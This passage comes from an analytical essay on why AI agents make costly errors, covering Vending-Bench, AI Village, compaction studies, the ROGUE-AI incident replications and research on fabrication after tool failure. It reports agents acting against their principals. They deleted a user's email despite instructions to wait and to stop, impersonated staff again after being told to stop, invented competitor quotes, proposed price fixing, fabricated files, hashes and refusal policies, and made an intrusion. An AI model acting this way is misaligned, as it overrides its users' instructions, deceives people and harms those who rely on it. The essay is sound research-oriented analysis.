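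These checks look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a session and can't examine every assumption behind each one. But a rule to verify the target before deleting anything would have applied to the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club and to that of the home directory. It might not have saved the SaaStr database if the deletion was a side effect of another step, as it was in the rebuilt version. An agent running a set of tests may not realise that it is deleting anything.

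Each of these agents could have used these checks to find the fact it lacked, without running an experiment or asking anyone. The incidents are therefore weaker support for step 2 of the optimist claim, as are the pricing errors at Anthropic's office shop.

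## How a false belief lasts and spreads

In the software incidents, a check of a few minutes would have revealed the missing fact. But such a check helps only if the agent then drops its false belief. Some agents have kept one for days or weeks while error messages, other agents and people contradicted it, partly because a mistake in an agent's context can influence every later turn.

### The business that closed itself

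*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the vending machine simulation that preceded Project Vend, provides an early case. It started each business with $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent ordered stock by email and sent instructions to a second agent, which filled the machine and collected the cash. At each step the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, or a little over 20,000 words, though it could save unlimited notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

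Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models, finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played for five hours. But its shortest run failed after about 18 simulated days because the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected arrival date, and another email followed when the goods were in storage. The agent told the second agent to fill the machine before the goods had arrived, and the second agent reported errors because it had nothing to put in. Waiting for the email about the goods being in storage would have solved the problem.

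The agent concluded instead that the system had failed. It also misread the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the game, when the real limit was ten days in a row without paying the fee. It looked for a support team that did not exist, wrote to an imaginary group of executives and announced that it was closing the business. The announcement had no effect on the simulation, so the $2 fee continued. The agent took this for theft and wrote to the FBI about "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It counted $24 stolen and $476 remaining. From then on it answered reminders to continue by declaring that the business was dead, and eventually it stopped replying.

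Most of these steps would make some sense if the previous one had been right. If the goods had arrived, the errors would have suggested a fault, and if the business had closed, nobody should have been charging it a fee. The errors and the fee were both evidence against the agent's beliefs, but each time the agent explained the evidence without changing the belief.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. After o3-mini failed to sort out its missing goods, it began typing the names of its tools as text instead of calling the tools, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked storage once, before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent daily legal threats, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

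The agents' small memory does not seem to explain why they stopped selling. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day the memory filled up and the average day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse than agents with smaller ones.

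Nine averages are weak evidence, and the comparison doesn't rule out forgetting. Once an agent's memory is full, it loses something old with every new message, so it might lose a crucial fact weeks later. But the delivery mistake can be explained without forgetting. The supplier's email was only a few days old, and the agents remembered the date in it but misunderstood what the date meant.

### Notes that turn mistakes into facts

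Saved notes can preserve a belief much longer than a context window can. In summer 2025, the agents in the AI Village competed to make the most profit from an online merchandise store. During the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded its own misclicks as software faults and came to believe that it was trapped.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, describes two weeks of system failures, in which a "Publish" button stopped working, the wrong program kept opening and its design files became inaccessible. The human editors added that its terminal had a real fault at one point. That fault would have made the imagined ones more convincing.

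The agent emailed the organisers' helpdesk but ignored the reply. It published its plea for help on day 99 of the Village. The next day, one of the organisers worked out that the agent was misusing a tool for locating buttons on the screen, and restarted its computer. According to the editors, the agent's store had gone online 13 days before the contest ended. The agent was surprised to hear that the store had made four sales and a profit of $22.

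The false story persisted after the contest. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a history of the contest written by a different AI model, states that Gemini never managed to list a product, but the sales figures show that it did. The summarising model probably relied on what Gemini had written at the time, in which case Gemini's own error has entered a public record.

*Belief Memory* (2026) calls the general problem "self-reinforcing error". Suppose an online service fails to respond several times because the agent has sent too many requests. If the agent saves the note "API X failed", it will avoid the service in later sessions and never find out that it works again. *Belief Memory* proposes saving several possible explanations for the failure, each with a probability, so that the agent has a reason to try again.

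The Gemini case can't show how much the notes mattered, because nobody ran a copy of the agent without them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports an experiment of that kind with agents that learn a computer game by writing themselves notes. One agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. An otherwise identical copy whose notes no longer mentioned throwing built taller towers. Other agents had written down different false beliefs or none, so the errors seem to come from what each agent happened to experience.

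Agents can introduce further errors when they condense their experience into general lessons, as many scaffolds have them do periodically. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept rewriting their lessons answered 43.2 per cent of problems correctly, while agents that kept the raw records of their attempts answered 76.6 per cent. Agents that added new lessons without rewriting old ones answered 50.0 per cent, so most of the loss came from turning experience into lessons, and only a small part came from rewriting the lessons.

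A wrong lesson is also hard to undo. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that a lesson affects what the agent does next, and the agent then draws new lessons from what it did. Deleting the original lesson leaves the later ones in place.

### Summaries that drop instructions

Many scaffolds summarise a long history and let the agent continue from the summary alone, a process engineers call compaction. An agent can lose a fact this way with no sign that anything is missing, because the summary reads as a complete account of the work.

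In February 2026, this happened to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. She was using OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues also used, on her email. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don’t action until I tell you to." The same setup had worked on a small test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

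The agent began deleting Yue's mail and carried on when she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted by Goldman (2026). Goldman's article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Her test inbox was a poor test because it was too small to trigger the event that removed the instruction.

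Yue's explanation is her own reconstruction, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) that the mechanism works. They gave a similar inbox and instruction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction and a scripted message such as "continue", it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them.

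The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 2 of those 25 (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, using the same summaries and inbox, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions instead of 30. Losing the instruction therefore caused much of the harm, but not all of it.

Across a wider set of chats and tasks, the summaries kept only 17 per cent of such instructions on average. To fix this, a small second model read each user message, copied any standing instruction into a list and attached the list to the summary. This kept more than 90 per cent of the instructions.

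Those tests mostly used small models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger ones on long programming tasks. In one task, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, which it read once at the start. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary is based on the one before, so a missing rule rarely comes back. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

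Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' requests about what to build, but 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without knowing what it has been told not to do. The agent can also reread its files to check its progress, whereas an instruction like Yue's may exist only in the conversation.

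Summarising more often made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with the largest context windows. A company that measured only task completion would therefore not notice that its agents were losing their instructions.

### The 93-person contact list

Agents that work together can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also repeat them. In June 2025, while the agents in the AI Village were preparing an event in Dolores Park to celebrate the story *Resonance*, o3 told the others about a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. According to AI Digest, o3 asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

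The empty file probably made things worse, because a file with the right name and no contents looks like lost data, whereas a search that finds nothing suggests that the list may never have existed. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list. According to AI Digest's AI-written history, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 even supplied hashes (fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk.

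Tekofsky estimates that every agent spent more than eight hours searching for the file. The agents ran for about two hours a day, so the search must have taken up most of those four days. People in the chat repeatedly told them that the file had never existed. The agents also believed that they had lost responses to their sign-up form, and Adam, one of the organisers, had to tell them that they had not. He suspected that one agent had made up the loss and that all of them had then saved it to memory.

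The separate memories explain why the correction took so long to work. An agent that doubted the list could check its own notes or ask the other agents, but everyone's notes mentioned the list. This would look like agreement among four independent sources, although all of them had the story from o3. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) identifies the same general error, in which agents treat agreement as evidence even when they agree only because they have copied one another. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the agents were too ready to go along with o3, which may also have contributed.

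The AI-written history says that two days before the event, when the agents thought nobody had confirmed, Claude Opus 4 opened the actual sign-up form and found eight replies with real names.

This episode supports step 2 of the optimist claim, that AIs will lack many of the facts their plans need, better than the pricing errors or the deleted databases do. In those cases the agents had not checked. The Village agents looked for days, and people told them the answer, yet they kept acting as though the list existed. Evidently an AI can lack a fact in practice even when the fact is freely available, at least if it is as credulous as these 2025 models were.

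### Histories that look clean

If an agent's record of its own mistakes can mislead it, an engineer might want to clean up the record before that agent continues or another takes over. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the cleanup changes only the history and leaves the mistake itself in place.

In the first experiment, agents filled in plans, such as a week of meals or venues, by looking up the right entry for each slot. The researchers took 319 saved moments where an agent had already made a wrong entry. They restored each moment exactly and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over, changing only the history that the new agent read. They then measured what share of the next few unfinished slots, usually including the wrong one, the new agent filled correctly.

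The new agents scored 50 per cent with the original history. Adding a note at the end that named the error and gave the correct entry raised the score to 66 per cent, while a note of the same length with no useful content produced a score of 51 per cent. The researchers also rewrote the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have made the correct entry, but the plan still contained the wrong one, and the score fell to 44 per cent.

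The right answer appeared in both the honest note and the rewritten history, so seeing it was not enough. One plausible explanation is that agents use the history to decide what remains to be done and give no further attention to a slot that appears finished. But the rewritten history hurt performance more on the other slots than on the one it misdescribed, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that. The note also helped mostly on the slot it named, and a real scaffold often would not know the correct entry.

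The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. The researchers stopped an agent just after it changed a database, for example by sending an email. They then independently varied whether the change had really happened and whether the agent's history recorded it as a success or a failure. The table shows how often the next agent completed the whole task.

| | History reports success | History reports failure |
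|---|---|---|
| Change did not happen | 28% | 45% |
| Change happened | 49% | 38% |

Agents did better when the history correctly showed whether a change had happened. Performance fell by 17 percentage points when agents believed in a change that had not happened, and by about 10 when they disbelieved one that had. Some of the difference may come from wording, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while success messages were often brief. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models the researchers tested.

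The false failure reports also led to duplicate entries. In tasks where the step had added an entry to a database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same entry again in 51 per cent of runs, compared with 4 per cent when the history correctly reported success. The Stockholm café's repeat orders may have been a milder version of this.

Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches on purpose, so their results don't show how common such mismatches are. Their source material gives some idea for the planning task. Agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, and in 393 of them (37 per cent) the plan contained a wrong entry that a tool had confirmed as saved. The entry had indeed been saved, but the tool's confirmation didn't cover whether it was right.

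### What ends a false belief

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a worse relapse in 2026. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the model wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary working through its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, another AI-written history, reports that the model had recorded 58 attacks in a week. On 22 June the organisers asked all the other agents to help it.

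The other agents persuaded Gemini to run simple tests. A one-line command fetched a web page, and a trial software installation found everything it needed. The "blocked connections" Gemini had noticed were a firewall's normal behaviour. Gemini then withdrew its theory. AI Village says the whole process took nine minutes, although the times in the AI-written history suggest it took over an hour.

These tests worked partly because they used typed commands, which don't depend on hitting the right button. Gemini had been judging its computer by clicking on things, which it did badly, so more clicking would have produced more apparent faults. The other agents could also tell Gemini, before it interpreted a result, what to expect if there was no adversary. On its own, Gemini could fit any result to its theory. When it searched the web successfully, it concluded that its wording had slipped past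 the adversary's filter.

An agent occasionally finds the evidence that corrects its false belief without help. In one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on its business early. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the vending machine. It tried again and made some sales. Backlund and Petersson note that such recoveries were rare.

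Corrections from people don't always work. They work poorly when the agent doesn't read them, as with the helpdesk's reply to Gemini, or when its notes and colleagues still support the old belief, as with the contact list. Evidence seems to help more than assurances. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile from 2026, says the agent still blames its tools before checking and retracts this only when someone shows it logs. Yue's words had no effect, and she had to get to the machine.

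A correction can also last without solving the underlying problem. A week after the other agents intervened, Gemini's notes still contained the full retraction, and Gemini had gone back to pursuing the Village's goals. But it was no better at them than before, and it now blamed its misclicks on software bugs instead of an adversary.

Starting a new session clears the context, which would probably have been enough for the agent that wrote to the FBI. It does less for an agent with saved notes, which the new session reads first. Erasing the notes too would remove the false beliefs, but also true ones and instructions like Yue's. A new agent also inherits whatever the old one did to the plan or the database, and it has little reason to look for a mistake that wasn't honestly recorded.

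## Telling missing knowledge from eagerness to help and weak reasoning

Some agents stopped making an error as soon as somebody told them the relevant fact, while others agreed with the correction and then repeated the error. The cause of each error matters because only errors caused by missing knowledge support step 2 of the optimist claim, that AIs will lack many of the facts their plans need.

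### Three explanations and a test

Suppose an agent sells a metal cube for less than it paid. If it didn't know what the cube cost, the problem was missing knowledge. If it knew the cost but gave in to a customer who wanted a bargain, the problem was eagerness to help. If it had the cost and the sale price in its context but never compared them, the problem was weak reasoning.

To find the cause of the error, an experimenter can repeat the sale with one thing changed: show the agent the cost, remove the customer's pleading, or use a model that reasons better. If only one of these changes stops the error, that change points to the cause.

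Real errors often have more than one cause. If the agent went wrong only because it lacked a price and the customer was insistent, then either supplying the price or removing the pressure would have prevented the loss. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures into seven types, such as false assumptions, forgetting and bad planning, and allows a single run to have several. When people independently classified 40 of the runs, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that even careful readers disagree fairly often about why an agent failed when they have only the record of the run.

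The three changes are also hard to make separately. Someone who tells an agent a fact often wants the agent to act on it, which puts some pressure on the agent. A model that reasons better has usually been trained differently too, and may know more.

### Onions, discounts and eggs

Nobody reran the shops and cafés with one thing changed, but people's corrections sometimes amounted to a rough version of the test.

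Seymour Cash cancelled the onion contract after an employee named the law against it, which suggests that it hadn't known about the law. But the employee was also objecting to the plan, and Seymour Cash had called the idea "Brilliant!" when a different employee proposed it. An agent that agrees with the latest speaker would have behaved the same way. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting the law turn up in a search result, with nobody objecting, or by having an employee cite a law that doesn't exist. Missing knowledge is still the most likely main cause, because the law is obscure.

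The office shopkeeper's staff discounts were a different case, because the agent resumed them within days of accepting a correction. It may have forgotten the conversation, but eagerness to please is a simpler explanation, since customers kept asking for discounts.

Nobody asked Mona, the Stockholm café's agent, for 120 eggs, so it wasn't under pressure to fulfill a request when it ordered them. Mona dropped one plan when it learned that the café had no stove, but then proposed using the high-speed oven. A better reasoner might have seen the problem with the oven, and might have asked about the kitchen before ordering, so the cause is a mix of missing knowledge and weak reasoning.

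Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of a similar mistake. The agent, Mona, applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street outside. The police sent the sketch back for revision. Mona lacked the facts about the street, but it could have realised this without looking anything up, and it could have asked a barista for a photograph.

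An error that looks almost the same can have a different cause. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs in November 2026 because his agent had put four cartons of 18 in his online shopping cart. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of his shopping list, but Smith replied that the list had no such line. The agent had the list and nobody had pressed it to buy eggs, so the error looks like a mistake in reading or reasoning.

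According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. It may have thought the order covered only the names it had already used. Otherwise, it knowingly broke the rule. It had no customer to please, so it seems to have been eager to finish the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol was when it shut down the wrong virtual machines. Eagerness to help can therefore mean either giving in to a person or pushing too hard to complete their work, and removing social pressure would help only with the first.

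### Did helpfulness training cause the errors?

After the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic suspected that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. It thought they had made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice" instead of following market principles.

Training may make assistants too eager to please. Companies train them partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer agreement. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites this as a reason for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that agreeable training could also make agents concede too early in negotiations, even without any failure of reasoning. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*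 (2026), reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Eagerness to help explains the shop's giveaways well but its other mistakes poorly. Errors caused by eagerness should mostly favour whoever was asking, as the discounts, the free goods and Seymour Cash's generous refunds did. The cubes fit too, since Anthropic blames their low prices partly on the agent's "zeal" to satisfy demand for them. But the agent also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which an eager shopkeeper would have accepted, and it kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer objected. The invented payment account helped nobody, and counting it as eagerness to give some answer about where to pay would make almost any confabulation a form of helpfulness.

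The drop in discounts in the second phase can't show how much pressure mattered, because Anthropic had also changed the model, the instructions and the tools.

*The Price of Agreement* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which agents answered financial questions from documents. When users disputed a correct answer, the agents' performance fell only slightly or moderately. It fell much further when the context contained personalised information that conflicted with the correct answer. Performance recovered when a second model filtered the input first. The documents contained the right answers throughout, so the agents did not lack the facts. The result suggests that an agent can go along with what a user seems to want even when the user hasn't argued for it.

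*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* describes another study, in which an agent assessed potential customers for a company. The agent accepted the word of a sales representative, who had an interest in the outcome, in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted it. A salesperson sometimes knows something the records lack, but not that often. The paper also notes that sycophancy has weakened in the newest models.

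At least one newer model has erred in the opposite direction. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports on a competitive version of the Vending-Bench simulation in which Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It also invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers. The onion plan ended once the law was named, but Claude Opus 5 proposed arrangements similar to price fixing even after recognising that fixing prices could break US antitrust law.

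So an agent trained as an assistant will not always be a generous shopkeeper. The simulation differed from the office shop in its model, instructions and customers, any of which could explain the contrast. Still, it shows that making an agent less eager to please customers may replace one kind of bad decision with another.

### ROGUE-AI

There were no controlled tests of the shops, but Wang and colleagues, who collected the 253 reports of agent incidents, have run such tests on other incidents. They rebuilt 96 of them offline with a method they call ROGUE-AI, producing 108 replications because some incidents have more than one. Software decided whether harm had occurred by inspecting the final state of the files, databases or accounts, and ignored what the agent said about it.

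Each replication has an ordinary task and a hazard, which is the part of the environment blamed in the original report. All but two of the 108 replications also have a matched control that lacks only the hazard. In the rebuilt SaaStr incident, for example, the hazard is that the tests use the production database. A file in the project states this, so the agent can find out before it runs the tests.

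Wang and colleagues define the effect of a hazard on a model M as

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The formula subtracts the probability of harm without the hazard from the probability of harm with it. "Do" means that the experimenters set the hazard themselves instead of comparing companies that have it with companies that don't. A company that lets its tests reach live data may also be careless in other ways, and such a comparison would mix the effects of that carelessness with the effect of the hazard.

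For example, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with a hazard (17.9 per cent) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2 per cent). The estimated effect is the difference, about 18 percentage points.

The five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with a hazard and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. Sixty of the replications involve an attacker, such as someone who plants instructions on a web page. In the other 48, which are closer to situational blunders, the models caused harm in 20 to 31 per cent of sessions.

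In 51 of the replications, none of the five models repeated the harm. Older or weaker models repeated it in 23 of these without changes, and it occurred in 16 more after adjustments, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the original report had left out. This brought the share of replications that reproduced the harm to 89 per cent. Some of the rest may have failed because the public reports describe the harmful command but not the conversation that led to it.

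The matched controls are strong evidence that the blamed hazards were necessary for the harm, but they don't show that the agents acted out of ignorance. In the SaaStr control, an agent can run the same tests for the same reason, and nothing is lost only because the tests use a temporary database. To explain the agent's choice, an experiment has to change what the agent knows, the pressure it is under, or the model.

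Differences between replications accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models for 2 per cent. The 2 per cent figure suggests that weak reasoning explains little of the variation, but it depends on which models are compared, and all five were fairly capable models of the same generation.

In one incident, an agent asked for a small payment sent about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated this mistake, while the five newer models never did. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12 per cent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for those five on the same set. All the models had the same facts available, so something about the better models prevented these errors.

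One mistake that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stopped making involved files stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The computer held only empty placeholders for some documents, and an agent reorganising the files copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. When Wang and colleagues tested this case in two commercial coding tools, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both lost the files in all three of their sessions. Tool outputs can show that such files contain zero bytes, so an agent can have this fact in its context and still miss what it means.

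The choice of model can matter a great deal in individual cases. Overall, the five models wiped the SaaStr records in about half of their sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did in 60 repeat sessions.

### Telling the agent about the danger

Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether information would stop the agents from causing harm. For each model, they chose the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often and ran three to five sessions of each version. Without any help, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of these sessions. The rates are so high because of this selection.

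They then added a note after every tool output. In one version, they stated both the hazard and its consequence. In the SaaStr replication, for example, they warned that the tests drop the production database. In another version, they gave only the fact. They also used a neutral note, the same length as the full warning but with no mention of the hazard, to check that extra text alone wasn't changing the agents' behaviour.

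| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Neutral note | 83–98% |
| Note giving only the fact | 58–82% |
| Note giving the fact and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

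Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 58 per cent of sessions when given only the fact, and in one session out of 40 (2 per cent) when the consequence was also spelled out. Missing knowledge explains part of the harm, since the fact alone helped, but most of this model's improvement came from spelling out the consequence.

The session records support the same conclusion. A model judged 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found that the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 sessions the agent had already read something that revealed it. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk.

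This makes such incidents weaker evidence for step 2. An AI that lacks a fact has to get it from somewhere, whereas an AI that has the fact but misses its importance may need only better reasoning. The distinction is imperfect because a consequence can itself be a missing fact. For example, an agent that knows its tests use a certain database may have no way to know that customers depend on it. A note about lost data also sounds more like an order to stop than a plain fact does, which may explain some of its effect.

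Taking the pressure out of the user's task also helped, especially with the two GPT models. GPT-5.6-sol then caused harm in only 16 per cent of sessions. Different models can evidently make the same mistake for different reasons.

To look for causes in individual sessions, Wang and colleagues stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step. They had the same model choose that step again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one edit at a time. In 118 sessions, at least one edit cut the harm by at least half, which they counted as removing it. In 62 of those, several edits did so, so the cause is mixed in the sense used here.

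In 63 sessions, removing the request for the harmful step or the pressure behind it was enough to prevent the step. In 53, a warning prevented it wherever the warning appeared. But in 42 sessions, 37 of them with Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent still took the harmful step even when a warning came immediately before it, and reducing the pressure didn't prevent it either.

The timing of a warning also mattered. In 19 sessions, the same warning worked when it appeared in the first tool output but not when it appeared just before the harmful step. By then, an agent may already have settled on a plan it would not have made if it had known about the danger earlier.

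When the agent had to get confirmation from a simulated user, none of the five models caused any harm. This result is useful to companies, but it does little to show why agents cause harm, because a user's refusal stops a harmful command whether the agent lacked knowledge, was too eager to help or reasoned poorly.

### Facts out of reach

In ROGUE-AI's warning experiment, the researchers knew the missing fact and could supply it. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the facts itself. Over ten days at a large technology company, Pinto directed Claude Code as it diagnosed eight database failures in a live system that sends marketing messages. The agent could read all the program's code but could not query the live database, so a person ran its queries and returned the results.

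Five of the eight failures depended on concurrency, meaning that several processes were working with the same data at once. Databases use locks, which reserve a row for one process at a time, to keep such processes from interfering with each other. A lock may last only moments, so the evidence had often disappeared by the time the agent looked. The agent started with a wrong diagnosis in all five cases but in none of the other three, although in one of those its first fix treated only the symptom.

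Pinto found that the agent lacked some necessary access in all five concurrency cases. In one case, this was the only problem. A process was waiting for a lock that an earlier part of the same work still held, and the agent had no live view of the locks. In the other four, the agent also reasoned badly.

One of those four began when messages were going out too slowly. The agent proposed and rejected six causes before finding a setting that limited retries to five batches of work per pass. It did lack access to live figures showing that the system had hit this limit. But it could have read the file containing the setting at any time, and it looked there last.

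In another case, two processes were each waiting for a lock the other held, and the program's log cut off the error report before the part that identified both. The database server had the full report, but the agent couldn't open it. The agent tried to work around the problem by making the program retry, and wrongly assumed that undoing the failed attempt would leave other unfinished work intact. The database software's documentation would have corrected that assumption.

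Pinto concludes that limited access was a more widespread problem than weak reasoning. The evidence is suggestive but thin. All eight failures came from one team and one system, and Pinto classified them alone, after taking part in the work, with no matched control. An investigator can also nearly always name something an agent could not see, so finding an access gap in all five cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

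The mix of models also makes it hard to tell missing knowledge from weak reasoning. An open-weights DeepSeek model handled about 79 per cent of the calls and Claude Opus about 17 per cent, and Pinto did not work out which model made each wrong guess. A stronger model might have avoided some of them, perhaps by reading the settings file sooner.

Even so, the hidden lock supports step 2 better than the deleted databases do. The agent had no quick way to check the locks and had to release a new version of the program just to look at them. But the company had restricted access for security, so the agent's ignorance was partly a human choice, like the deliberate limits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect good practice to preserve.

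### Tools that fail without saying so

An agent may also fail to realise that it has not received the fact it asked for. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a flight's status, and made every tool return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value that the result could not support, or refused by citing a made-up policy or limitation. The label doesn't require intent to deceive.

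In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to 14.10 per cent of 688 requests. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but 45.3 per cent when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

Telling the model that the tool had failed removed the error completely, which makes the error look like missing knowledge. But the model's context also contained the word "[REDACTED]", from which a careful reader would have concluded that the value was missing, and the model failed to draw that conclusion.

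Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction that supplied no facts about the particular request. It told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, and to choose `FAILED` whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent. Ninety-two answers improved and one got worse.

Two other instructions told the model to verify the result but gave it no failure label to use, and they left the rate at 4.51 and 6.54 per cent. Sethi and colleagues infer that the important change was giving the model an accepted alternative to answering. If they are right, pressure to answer was part of the cause, though it came from the set-up rather than from an insistent person. The instruction with the failure label also listed the signs of failure and made the model decide before it wrote anything else, so it may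 have improved the model's reasoning too.

A different model from the same family graded the answers, and one person checked only 30 of its grades. Three other models showed a similar pattern in a smaller set of tests. Every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the results can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. Rejecting good data could also harm a business run by an agent.

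### The main cases by likely cause

The table sorts the main cases by the change that would most probably have prevented the error. "Mixed" means that more than one change might have prevented it. These classifications are judgements based on the published accounts, except where controlled tests exist.

| Case | Likely cause | Mixed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion contract | Missing knowledge and eagerness to please | Mixed | The agents dropped the plan when an employee named the law, but that employee was also objecting |
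| Staff discounts | Eagerness to please | Possibly, with forgetting | The discounts returned within days of a correction |
| Metal cubes sold at a loss | Missing knowledge and eagerness to please | Mixed | The agent rushed to meet demand without checking costs |
| Irn-Bru offer | Weak reasoning | No | General knowledge was enough to see that $100 was a high price |
| Eggs for a café with no stove | Missing knowledge and weak reasoning | Mixed | Learning about the stove ended one plan but led to the oven idea |
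| MacBooks for $5 | Missing knowledge and eagerness to please | Mixed | The agent mistook customers for staff, but the price was absurd from anyone |
| $1 "Happy Hour" | Eagerness to please | No | The agent had the numbers it needed to see the loss |
| Forged board documents | Missing knowledge and weak reasoning | Mixed | The agents could not verify the documents, but the story was implausible |
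| SaaStr database | Missing knowledge and weak reasoning | Mixed | In tests by Wang and colleagues, either a separate database or a different model could prevent the loss |
| PocketOS database | Missing knowledge and eagerness to finish the task | Mixed | The agent guessed what the volume held, and nobody had asked it to delete anything |
| DataTalks.Club database | Weak reasoning | No | The agent had just loaded the file that listed the live platform |
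| Shumer's home directory | Weak reasoning | No | The agent lost track of a value that it had tried to change itself |
| Claude Mythos 5's intrusion | Eagerness to finish the task | Possibly, with missing knowledge | Stronger evidence that the systems were real barely changed its actions |

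## Which mistakes come to light

Somebody noticed every real-world blunder described so far. Unnoticed mistakes can't appear in news stories or company blog posts, but they matter for step 4 of the optimist claim, that people would see and understand an AI's failures in time. They also matter for step 2, because the known cases may give a distorted picture of what agents get wrong.

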